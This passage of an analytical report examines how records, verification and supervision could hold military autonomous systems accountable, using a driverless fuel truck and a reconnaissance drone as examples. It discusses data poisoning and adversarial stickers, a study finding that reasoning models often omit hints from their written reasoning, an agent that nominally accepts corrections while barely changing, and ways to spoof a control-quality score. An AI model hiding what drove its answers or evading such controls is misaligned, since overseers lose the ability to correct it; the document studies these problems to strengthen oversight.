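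If the force keeps only the detection records, an investigator can't check the software against the scene. A vehicle that the software missed won't appear in the records. She can see that the lorry scored 41% but not that dust was the reason, and if the software labelled a water tanker "rocket launcher", she can't discover the mistake. Engineers also can't run a new version of the network on the old flight to see whether it would have done better.

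A compromise is to keep all the detection records and add 30 seconds of video around each decision. With 200 decisions in a flight, the video takes up 7.5 GB. Because the software's own decisions determine which video is saved, the clips will cover a doubtful detection but not a vehicle the software missed, so some clips should come from random times.

Detection records also need only 80 kbit/s, so a drone can often send them home during the flight over a radio link that couldn't carry the video. If the enemy shoots the drone down, the records it sent before losing contact survive.

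### Recorders in aircraft, cars and robots

Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). The early ones recorded the time, navigation data, the positions of the control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern recorders store more than 1,000 parameters, including the heading, speed and altitude selected on the autopilot. Investigators can use these autopilot settings to compare what the crew asked for with what the aircraft did, and the orders and limits in the truck's log serve the same purpose.

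The UN rules for automated cars focus on who was in control. UN Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires automated lane-keeping systems to have a recorder that records when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Where appropriate, each entry gives a reason, such as the driver turning the wheel, and investigators must be able to identify the software version in use at the time. The data must survive a crash of the severity used in standard tests and be readable without the car's main power supply.

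The time stamps may be wrong by up to one second, which is accurate enough to show whether the driver or the system was steering. But if the records of two machines with this tolerance are compared, events less than two seconds apart could appear in the wrong order, and a truck at 72 km/h travels 40 metres in two seconds.

The recorder's limited contents reflect its purpose. The UN working group decided that the recorder's main job was to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Investigators may also use the data to settle liability, but the group did not treat that as the goal.

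Newer rules require more data. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a project for the British government, Chen and Hynd (2025) note that ordinary crash recorders typically store data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Chen and Hynd asked collision investigators which data were essential and which were merely useful, then tested the list on invented accidents. They wanted continuous measurements around an incident as well as a list of events, so that a regulator could compare what the system did with what its maker had promised.

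UNECE adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules require every such vehicle to store safety-relevant data and make them available for oversight (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs shows that, during drafting, the working group agreed to require images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a triggering event.

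Seven seconds is reasonable for a car, because its own cameras often capture the cause of a collision, but it would not be enough for the supply truck. A recorder triggered by the stop at 06:17:02 would miss the turn, nearly three minutes earlier, and the drone's detection, nearly eight minutes earlier. When one machine acts on another's reports, the recording must go back at least to the oldest report in use.

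Robots have no comparable rule, but in 2017 Winfield and Jirotka proposed a recorder for them called an "ethical black box". Winfield and colleagues published a draft standard in 2022 that covers social robots, which interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder can't affect the robot. The recorder stores the time from its own clock and from the robot's separately, and it overwrites the oldest entries when full.

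The draft has fields for sensor readings, camera images, the strength of the wireless link, the commanded and actual positions of each motor, and each decision with the reason for it. But all of these are optional, as is the robot's version number, so a robot could comply with the draft while recording little more than the time. The draft also protects each entry with a non-cryptographic checksum, which detects accidental damage but not careful forgery. The draft was a first version for discussion, and an army that adopted it would have to make many of the optional fields compulsory.

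*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), an earlier and more ambitious account, says the recorder would store the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning, so that an investigator could "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That is plausible for a program that applies written rules, because each state means something, such as "rule 4 forbids this road". A recorder could also save the internal states of the drone's neural network, but these are long lists of numbers that no investigator can read as reasons.

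### Sealed records of attacks

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wanted records that could enforce a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Inspectors can't confirm beforehand that a remotely controlled weapon has no autonomous mode, because new software could add one after they leave. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking after an attack whether a person had controlled it.

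1. The control station saves the video and data on the operator's screen, a view of her hands on the controls, her commands, and codes that identify her and her commander.
2. A device called a glass box, whose design is public, stores a hash of this record and the time of the command to attack.
3. The station sends the hash and time to another glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
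4. International inspectors collect the hashes regularly. If they suspect a violation, they ask the state for the original record and check that its hash matches.

The command must come before the shot, and comparing their recorded times is a simple way to check this. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove who gave the command. They suggest that the operator and commander carry physical keys, but someone else could use those keys.

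The state keeps the original records, and inspectors learn nothing about its tactics from the hashes. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests that inspectors request the originals months later for attacks chosen at random or because something looks odd, such as a reaction too fast for a person. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks, but he says the possibility of cheating still needs systematic study.

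Because the record includes the operator's screen, an inspector could see whether the operator had two seconds or two minutes to judge a target. But the record starts just before the operator selects the target. At Minab, such a record might have shown a person approving a site labelled as military, but the labelling error was already years old. To explain wrong targets as well as prove human control, a record must also show where the intelligence came from.

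### Traceability in visual reconnaissance

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a paper by the German sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, applies traceability to systems that help people interpret images. In each of its three invented scenarios, traceability means that the system explains its results and logs the user's actions. In two of them, on a submarine and at a military camp, the user must also click to confirm each step or update.

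In one scenario, a submarine's software can't determine whether an approaching boat is civilian or military. A warning appears, and the officer has to click to continue. The software then overlays a heatmap on the picture, marking the parts that most affected each label. The military label depends mainly on something at the bow, which the officer recognises as a whaling harpoon. He orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

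To show that this is feasible, the researchers ran real software on a picture of a whaling ship. The software gave 28% to "training ship", which they treat as fairly civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat". The heatmap highlighted the harpoon. They had chosen the picture for this purpose, so the result shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

The other scenarios involve a camp where software helps an officer distinguish children playing from an armed truck, and a town where a chat program advises an operator on whether vehicles are lawful targets. The paper reports no trial with real users.

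According to the paper, logging the compulsory clicks ensures "that informed decisions were taken". But a click, like pressing an approval button, doesn't show what the officer understood, and he may click without reading if the system requires it 50 times an hour. The log would be more useful if it also recorded how long each explanation was open. An experiment could include some deliberately wrong explanations and count how many he accepted.

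In the camp scenario, the officer also gets information that the system doesn't receive, by radio and from soldiers who speak to him directly. If he overrules the software because a scout has just called, the log will make it look as if he rejected good advice for no reason. A short spoken note at the time would fix this, although people under fire may not stop to make one.

### When the machine doesn't come back

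An attack that destroys a truck may also destroy its recorder. Crash-proof cases offer some protection, but designers build them to survive collisions and fires rather than a direct missile hit. The truck can instead transmit its record before the danger comes. For weapons that destroy themselves in an attack, Altmann proposes sending the information immediately beforehand to the control station, which stores and seals it. This works only while nobody is jamming the radio. Copying short records to every drone or truck within range improves the chances that a copy survives.

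If the enemy captures the truck intact, its log reveals the routes, the depot's hours, the names of supervisors and the score below which the drone ignores a vehicle. Encryption can protect most of this if the truck carries only the public key, which encrypts entries, and the private key needed to decrypt them stays at headquarters, so that the truck can't read its own log. A captor will still learn something from the current map and orders, which the truck needs in readable form.

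Encrypting the log preserves the evidence if a captured truck is recovered. Some designers may prefer a log that erases itself on capture, but someone on the unit's own side could also use the erase command to hide what they had done.

Secrecy creates a similar conflict after the event, because a unit may be willing to release the entry about the turn but not the rest of the day's log. The investigator can't check that entry against an ordinary hash of the whole log without having the whole log. Engineers can instead build a Merkle tree by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the resulting codes in pairs, and so on until one code remains. For a log of 1,024 entries, the unit can then release one entry with ten codes, and the investigator can confirm that the entry belongs to the sealed log.

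Altmann writes that nobody can reconstruct the original information from its hash. That holds for a video, but an enemy could recover an entry as short as "turn into valley road" by hashing a few thousand likely phrases and seeing which one matches. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

None of these methods can make a government hand over a record, but a seal held by an outside body proves that the record existed. The government would then have to refuse openly or explain why it was missing.

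### Reasons written by a language model

Chat assistants like the one in the German town scenario can give reasons in plain words, but a record of those reasons may leave out what actually changed the answer, because the reasons are themselves model output. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB suggest building such assistants partly on large language models, but warn that these models lack interpretability.

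Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured faithfulness by asking models exam questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old, and exam questions differ from military advice, so the percentages don't carry over to a system in service. But the result shows that an investigator can't assume a model's written reasons are complete.

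Suppose the depot's assistant recommends the valley road and writes that report 88 showed it was clear. An investigator can test that explanation by running the assistant 100 times with the report and 100 times without it. If it recommends the valley road 90 times in both cases, the report made no measurable difference, even though the assistant cited it. If it recommends the road 90 times with the report and 15 times without it, the report clearly affected the recommendation, though something else may have affected it too.

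To run that test, she needs the exact model version, the full text it received, any documents it looked up, and the settings that control how much its answers vary. If an outside company runs the model and has since replaced it, she may have only the explanation. The unit should keep the inputs, make sure it can still use the old version, and file the explanation as text the assistant wrote, not as the cause of its recommendation.

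## Can reliability, verification and records replace constant human control?

The case for replacing constant human control rests on four premises.

1. Constant control is too slow or impossible.
2. Where people do supervise a system, they catch few of its errors.
3. Engineers can limit its failures in advance.
4. Records keep people answerable and let the force correct its mistakes.

If human supervision is slow and weak, that is a good reason to give it up only if limits and records can serve the same purpose. Each of these conditions holds for only some tasks, so the answer may differ between the truck's steering and the drone's labels.

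### Is constant control too slow or impossible?

When hills block contact with an uncrewed supply truck for 20 minutes, constant control is impossible. The unit could still avoid unsupervised driving by sending a crewed truck, putting up a relay aircraft, or having the truck stop whenever it loses contact. The loss of contact justifies sending the truck unsupervised only if those options would be worse than the errors a supervisor would have prevented.

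The US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, rejects the broader claim that machines have become too fast for people to control. He argues that a commander can control a machine without repeating its analysis, just as a conductor can keep an orchestra in time without playing every instrument. But the commander also has to notice when something goes wrong. A conductor hears a wrong note at once, while a supervisor whose screen shows only "valley road clear" gets no sign that dust has hidden a lorry.

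Often only part of a task is too fast for a person. ARI, an advocacy group in Washington, quotes a 2016 study in which the analyst Paul Scharre argued that people could often keep authorising targets without much delay, because homing missiles already steer themselves. Similarly, the supervisor can approve a road while the software steers and brakes. Human approval is harder to keep in defence against rockets. DiNapoli describes the Army's C-RAM gun, which tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds and shoots them down after an operator presses a button. A former operator said that this "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to".

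Some analysts add that a country that insists on human control will lose to one that doesn't. DiNapoli answers that the same reasoning would count against any rule in war, including the ban on chemical weapons. He is right that a military disadvantage doesn't by itself decide whether to require human control, but a force still has to work out how large the disadvantage is for each task.

### How many errors do supervisors catch?

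People notice fewer of an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers did two manual tasks in a simple flight simulation while software monitored the engines, and they had to notice when the software missed a fault. They noticed about a third of its misses when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. A dependable truck planner would therefore put its supervisor in the conditions where people notice fewer failures.

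People also tend to follow bad advice from software. ARI cites a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, which drew largely on medicine. In the studies they could combine, wrong advice made people 26% more likely to reach a wrong decision than no advice did.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a security task in which they identified aircraft with the help of a suggestion from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the aid was said to be. If soldiers respond in the same way, a brief introduction to a new system could leave them more trusting than no introduction.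 But the participants were members of the public, so the study didn't measure how many errors a trained supervisor would catch.

ARI's military evidence comes from accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The Army then had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. A second accident followed when an officer ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. The safeguard depended on the officer understanding what the software would do next, but according to a 2017 study of the Patriot by John Hawley, the officer either didn't know it would fire or forgot in the heat of the moment.

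A supervisor who catches few errors can still be useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that the truck would take a closed road on 1 run in 1,000 and that the supervisor catches 30% of these mistakes. Over 10,000 runs, she would prevent three of the ten expected failures. If she also stops 1 correct run in 100, she would cause about 100 needless delays, or about 33 for each failure prevented. At half an hour each, those 33 delays add up to about 17 hours of delay to fuel deliveries. Most commanders would accept that to avoid an ambush, but not to avoid a short detour.

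The premise is therefore too general. Supervision that catches only a small share of errors is a poor main safeguard, but whether a force should drop it depends on how much harm it still prevents and whether the force could improve it.

### Redesigning the supervisor's job

ARI wants to change the conditions that weaken supervision by having Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and the rule wouldn't apply to defensive systems that must respond without delay.

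According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. In one study it cites, on drivers of automated cars (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched traffic animations in a laboratory and then placed the cars from memory. Their errors about the layout levelled off after 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of speed was still improving at 20. Five seconds might be enough to see a launcher symbol on a map, but would hardly be enough to open the video and recognise a farmer's water tanker.

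ARI concedes that time is only a precondition. Operators also need to understand the system and the situation. They need an interface that shows the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question that recommendation. Because most of this is fixed once a system is in service, ARI wants suppliers to document known failure modes and suitable uses before they win a contract.

Engineers can look for weak points between person and machine at the design stage. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose a method for this in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. Engineers draw the machine's decision steps beside the person's, mark each point where information passes between them, and list what could go wrong there. They then trace each possible failure to its causes and effects.

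The paper's example is an invented air traffic control system that recommends where to fit an unexpected aircraft into the landing order. The recommendation may change too often or take too long to understand. After this happens a few times, a controller may ignore the system even when it is right, or accept its advice without understanding it. The example shows how the method works but does not test whether it finds more faults than other methods.

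The supply truck could have the same problem. Suppose its software recommends the ridge whenever it estimates a more than 50% chance that the valley is blocked. If successive estimates are 49%, 51%, 48% and 52%, the recommendation changes each time, and the supervisor may stop reading it. Engineers can prevent this by having the software switch to the ridge only above 60% and back to the valley only below 40%, but it will then respond more slowly to a real but gradual change.

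Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. A supervisor who accepts every recommendation may be inattentive, or the recommendations may all be right. The unit can check by planting errors that the truck can't act on, such as a false "clear" report in a simulated run. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is better than assuming that her presence makes the truck safe. The test should take place during ordinary shifts, because a supervisor who expects planted errors will look harder than usual.

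If her catch rate stays low after such changes, the unit should stop counting on her as a safeguard and restrict the truck accordingly. Leaving her at the screen without acknowledging this would create false confidence.

### What limits set in advance leave out

Engineers can limit failures well when they can state the limit exactly, as with the truck's geofence. They can't state an exact limit for every way the drone might mislabel a vehicle, and an enemy can make the problem worse before anyone switches the drone on.

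An enemy who can alter the images used to train the drone's software can teach it to treat a certain type of military lorry as civilian. ARI calls this data poisoning and says that neither the operator nor the software can detect it in real time, because the software is working as it was trained to. If testers take their images from the same corrupted collection, the software can score well by repeating the error. Images from an independent source would help reveal it, provided that they include the affected type of lorry.

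Small physical changes can also cause large errors. ARI describes how researchers put pieces of tape on a stop sign, and an image-recognition system classified it with high confidence as a speed limit sign. A person would probably still have recognised the stop sign. This is a good argument for human checks, but only if the person sees the sign itself and not the software's label for it.

Even a system that meets its specification may do something a person would have avoided. DiNapoli imagines an autonomous armed drone that follows a group of enemy fighters through a city. It waits until they leave a crowded street, then fires while a few civilians are still nearby, although there would have been none one block further on. He supposes that the strike complies with the law of war, because the drone took feasible precautions and the civilian deaths were not excessive compared with the military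 advantage.

A tester would record that strike as a success. Designers could add a rule that makes the drone wait whenever a safer moment is likely, but they would have to think of it beforehand. Some human crews would also have fired early. The example supports human involvement in decisions that call for mercy or restraint beyond what the rules require, but choosing a road for a fuel truck seldom calls for either.

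### Synthesized Command

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano argue that commanders should exercise most of their authority through limits set in advance. They say a final human approval comes too late, because the software may already have moved forces and narrowed the options. Requiring approval for every earlier step would lose the speed that made the software attractive.

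Their alternative, called Synthesized Command and Control or SYNTHComm, translates a commander's intent into constraints and weightings before the operation. On the supply road, the commander could forbid routes through the village and specify how much delay is acceptable to avoid a given risk of ambush. The planner would apply those choices to every route, including those it chooses without radio contact.

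The model represents a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f). Low frequencies stand for slow-changing influences, such as the commander's objectives and policy limits, and high frequencies for quick reactions to local events, such as steering round a crater. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum according to the mission, the acceptable risk and the conditions. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives the governed behaviour, S(f).

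This is still closer to an analogy than to a design. The article gives no method for measuring the frequency of a decision, no worked example and no trial. It also defines S(f) in two ways, as the resulting behaviour in the text and as supervisory constraints in the figure caption. Weightings suit preferences, such as how much delay to accept for a safer road, but they are a poor way to express a ban. A planner that gives "avoid the village" a very high weight may still enter the village if the alternative scores badly enough. The model also allows for constraints, but engineers would have to keep them separate from the weightings.

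In *AI Versus AI*, Annett and Giordano (2026) present Synthesized Command as a synthesis of human cognition and artificial intelligence. The model would not remove people altogether. Annett and Giordano proposed in April that it include mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past defined thresholds, outputs that people can inspect, and decision logs that they can audit. They consider passive monitoring insufficient.

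The checkpoints matter most in situations the commander didn't foresee when giving instructions. But software can stop at a checkpoint only if it detects that one applies. If the drone labels a school bus as an army lorry, the software detects no escalation and doesn't call anyone.

### What makes human control meaningful?

Meaningful human control requires that people understand a system well enough, and keep enough power over it, to be responsible for what it does. States have not agreed on a definition. DiNapoli compares four proposals, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, CNAS, the campaign group Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross. All except the CNAS proposal require that a person be able to intervene.

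DiNapoli thinks that requirement too narrow, partly because at least 30 countries already use autonomous or semi-autonomous defensive systems. He considers control generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. He compares this to a father who lets his own child walk ahead in a park but takes her hand at a busy road. A neighbour's child, whom he hasn't taught, needs closer attention.

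On this definition, testing and verification are forms of human control, so the dispute over replacing it is partly about words. The substantive disagreement is whether someone must be able to step in while the system is acting. DiNapoli reports that the Red Cross is unsure whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control during operation. It often can for a truck that can stop safely by itself, but even a well-run test programme won't stop a missile that has misidentified its target.

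DiNapoli applies his standard to developing, selecting and engaging targets, and takes no position on how much human control logistics requires. The standard therefore covers the drone's labels when they help build a target list, but not its reports to the fuel truck.

The main objection to requiring meaningful human control, made by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, is that the standard has no measurable criteria for fast or widely distributed operations. They raise the same objection to the US alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't define how much judgement is enough. They want governments to pair either standard with performance benchmarks, tests in unfamiliar conditions, audits of failures and monitoring after deployment.

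DiNapoli regards flexibility as an advantage. Courts have long asked whether someone acted as a reasonable person would, and they have developed the meaning of that standard case by case. But courts publish their reasoning, while many military decisions about AI are secret, so practice can't clarify a military standard as easily. A programme manager also needs to know before delivery whether a design passes. Flexible wording can work in a general rule if each programme adds its own figures, such as how long the supervisor has to decide and what share of planted errors she must catch.

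### Scoring control during operation

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes continuously measuring human control over military AI agents, which interpret instructions in ordinary language, make plans and use other software. Such an agent might misread an order, or formally accept a correction while hardly changing what it does. Sahoo's control quality score combines six measures, each from 0 to 1.

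| Measure | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | 1 minus the average difference between what operators meant and what the agent understood |
| Correction | The change in behaviour after a correction, divided by the change the operator intended, then compared with a target and capped at 1 |
| Agreement | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any key question, as a share of the maximum allowed |
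| Reversibility | The share left of a budget for actions that people can't undo |
| Contact | 1 minus the time since the last confirmed check-in, as a share of the maximum allowed |
| Group coherence | The share of machines that respond correctly and follow their last orders |

The overall score is the lowest of the six. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. From 0.6 to 0.8, operators check more often, and below 0.6 the agent may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, it holds its position and needs permission for each action, and below 0.2 it carries out a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base. Separate software enforces these limits so the agent can't override them through its own reasoning.

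Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data, and three become confident that an important target is nearby. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to disregard the target, but one moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, which limits all eight to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target and blocks the false source, and by minute 45 the score has risen to 0.86.

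The scenario is useful for showing that the score assumes only the worst measure matters. Taking the minimum prevents five good measures from hiding a bad one, but it also ignores how good those five are. When the score was 0.58, agreement was 0.58 and correction was 0.67. If the drones had obeyed the correction perfectly, the score would still have been 0.58. The minimum therefore can't reflect the combined effect of the two problems, although Sahoo writes that it does.

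The reversibility score also rises without explanation, from 0.71 in minute 33 to 0.86 twelve minutes later. A used budget doesn't refill by itself, so the score could rise only if the commander enlarged the budget, which the scenario doesn't mention. Another problem is that an agent that uses its budget exactly as planned will lose autonomy once it has used more than 40%, even though its commander controls it as well as before.

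The agreement measure counts any disagreement as a loss of control, whichever side is right. The score falls when the drone correctly reports a lorry on a road that the supervisor believes is empty, but stays high when the supervisor believes a false report from the drone. At Minab, officials' accounts suggest that the people who approved the targets believed what the database recorded about the school, so this measure would have given no warning.

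Much depends on the maximum values, which somebody has to choose. Suppose the supply truck's limit for the contact measure is 20 minutes. The score would then restrict the truck to reversible actions after eight minutes without radio and trigger its safe behaviour after 16. To keep the score at 0.6 after 20 minutes without radio, the unit would have to set the limit at 50 minutes. The formula doesn't determine the right limit, and only trials with the radio off could help the unit choose it.

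Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration with real data and that supplying the system's inputs could overload operators, since the supervisor would have to state her confidence on every key question while watching several trucks. An enemy could also manipulate the score, for example by faking signs of trouble so that healthy drones stop working. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved ranges, though this would make the system harder for its own operators to predict.

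Despite these problems, parts of the proposal are usable now. An operator can send a small, harmless correction during a mission and see whether the machine obeys. A unit can also show the supervisor the six measures separately, which would be more informative than a single number.

### What a record can do after harm

Records can help people attribute harm, compensate the victims and correct the fault. They can't undo the harm, and they prevent later harm only if someone acts on them.

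Attributing responsibility requires more than the log of the machine that failed. In DiNapoli's example, a commander orders a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, and the drone kills a civilian. If many men in the area wore blue hats, the commander's description was too broad. If the drone confused blue with yellow, the fault may lie with its designers and testers. If the drone could never tell the colours apart and nobody had told the commander, those who trained the operators may be responsible. DiNapoli concedes that responsibility may be hard to establish in practice and that any assessment has to start from traceability and records.

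Compensation requires a government to accept what the records show. The US military rejected the Barisha strike survivor's claim. A preserved video could strengthen such a claim, but the injured person cannot see it unless the military or a court provides it.

Correcting a fault can take time, and the force may keep using the faulty system in the meantime. Suppose ten trucks with the same planner make a total of 20 runs a day, and a fault harms someone on 1 run in 100. If an investigation takes two weeks and nobody suspends the trucks, they will make another 280 runs and harm people on about three of them, however good the log is. Records are therefore a better substitute for supervision in fuel forecasting, where errors are frequent but minor, than in targeting, where the first error may do serious harm.

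People may be more careful if they expect an investigation. A developer who knows that someone will compare the code with the contract has a reason to recheck the code. But this incentive works only on people, and only if they expect consequences.

### Who could answer for an error?

| Person | Possible fault on the supply road | Evidence | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The planner measured a report's age from its arrival | The code and the specification | The contract didn't define "age" |
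| Tester | Nobody tested the drone in dust | The test plan and results | The unit used it outside the tested conditions |
| Commander | She sent the truck out in dust despite the stated limits | Her orders and the statement she received | Nobody told her about the limits |
| Supervisor | He ignored a clear warning before the fork | A record of his screen and commands | He had 20 seconds and was helping four other trucks |

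More than one person may be at fault, and someone may share responsibility without deserving punishment. These defences are why each person's duty needs to be written down in advance. If the commander has to sign the list of tested conditions before departure, she can't later say she never saw it, and the tester can't leave dust off the list unnoticed.

One of DiNapoli's own examples casts doubt on his claim that once a state has ensured meaningful human control, "accountability naturally flows" to the people who exercised it. In August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. Control of the steering had moved from one station on the bridge to another, which confused the crew. The Navy blamed the crew's mistakes and poor knowledge of their equipment. It charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer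 with dereliction of duty.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the new touch-screen steering system had made those mistakes more likely. In the mode the ship was using, another station could take over the steering by itself. Yet ProPublica reported in 2019 that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest operator takes the blame for a fault in the wider system.

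Good records could make that outcome less likely, because they would show what the crew saw and how the software responded. They could also make it more likely if they cover operators minute by minute but omit the decisions of designers and buyers. If responsibility is to shift to designers and buyers, development must therefore be recorded just as carefully. Annett and Giordano accept that responsibility must extend to the design of the system, including its constraints and the conditions for changing modes, but they don't say how a commander or an engineer would be held responsible.

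### Reporting incidents

Sahoo proposes a mandatory review whenever the control quality score falls below 0.6. Reviewers would reconstruct events from the logs, find the causes, assign responsibility and update the rules. National regulators would conduct or oversee the review. The technical details could remain classified, but civilian overseers would learn that the incident had happened, who was accountable and what had changed.

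A score can't be the only trigger, because it can stay high during a serious error. The supply unit should also report any entry onto a closed road, any gap in the log, any time the supervisor had to stop the truck, and any harm, whatever the instruments showed. Reports of near misses are especially useful because they reveal faults before anyone is hurt.

A supervisor who expects to take the blame has a reason to keep quiet about a near miss. The unit can reduce this problem by letting her report to a safety office outside her chain of command and by not punishing honest mistakes. This protection may also shield someone who was careless, so it should not cover deliberate violations or concealment.

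Other units that use the same software also need the report. Sahoo suggests sharing anonymised findings internationally and creating an aviation-style reporting system that could help states distinguish a loss of control from a deliberate attack. States may hesitate to reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, but units within one armed force have less reason to withhold reports from each other.

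### When should a system lose autonomy?

If nobody can withdraw a system's autonomy, the records have little effect on what it does next. The unit needs to decide beforehand which findings require action and who must take it.

| Finding | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The radio gap exceeds the tested limit | The truck carries out its approved fallback | Onboard monitor |
| Dust exceeds the tested conditions | A person approves each route from separate evidence, or the truck waits | Supervisor |
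| The software's fingerprint is wrong, or the recorder is off | The truck doesn't leave | Depot crew |
| The supervisor misses many planted errors | She gets fewer trucks and a better display, or the unit stops relying on her | Commander |
| The truck crosses a boundary that engineers had proved it couldn't | Every truck with that software stops until someone finds the false assumption | Programme office |
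| Failures exceed the claimed rate | The trucks return to human approval during an investigation | Commander, on a tester's advice |
| Another office connects the drone's labels to a target list | That connection closes until the force has tested and reviewed the new use | Owner of the shared map |

A single crossing of the "impossible" boundary is enough for a trigger, because it disproves the claim. Trucks that meet a claimed failure rate, however, can still fail several times in a month by chance. If they fail on an average of 1 run in 1,000 and make 600 runs a month, they will have three or more failures in about 2.3% of months. If the unit set its trigger at three failures in a month, trucks that meet the claim would have about a 24% chance of setting it off at least once in a year.

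The same trigger is slow to catch unreliable trucks. If they fail on 1 run in 200, five times the claimed rate, they will reach three failures in only about 58% of months. A lower trigger would catch them sooner but cause more false alarms. The unit should therefore investigate every serious failure, use the monthly count to catch a gradual decline, and make someone responsible for keeping that count.

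There also needs to be a rule for when an update requires a new review. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that Directive 3000.09 doesn't define which changes to an AI model are substantial enough to require one, or how often testers should re-evaluate a model that keeps learning. A cautious rule would treat any retraining of the drone's network as substantial until tests of the new version show otherwise. The unit could keep running the old version in the meantime, unless the update fixes a dangerous fault.

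The commander who needs fuel tonight has the strongest reason to keep the trucks running, and she also knows best what will happen if the fuel doesn't arrive. A workable compromise is to let anyone on the list reduce autonomy immediately, but require someone outside the unit to approve restoring it. In an emergency, the commander could overrule the restriction in writing for a fixed period, and an independent office would review each case. If she overrules it every week, either the restriction is unrealistic or the unit depends on a system that isn't ready.

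A commander can withdraw autonomy only if the unit has another way to deliver fuel. If the unit has sold its crewed trucks and reassigned the drivers, the commander can't stop the driverless trucks without stopping the fuel supply. The unit would have to keep some drivers in practice on both roads and include their wages when it calculates what autonomy saves.
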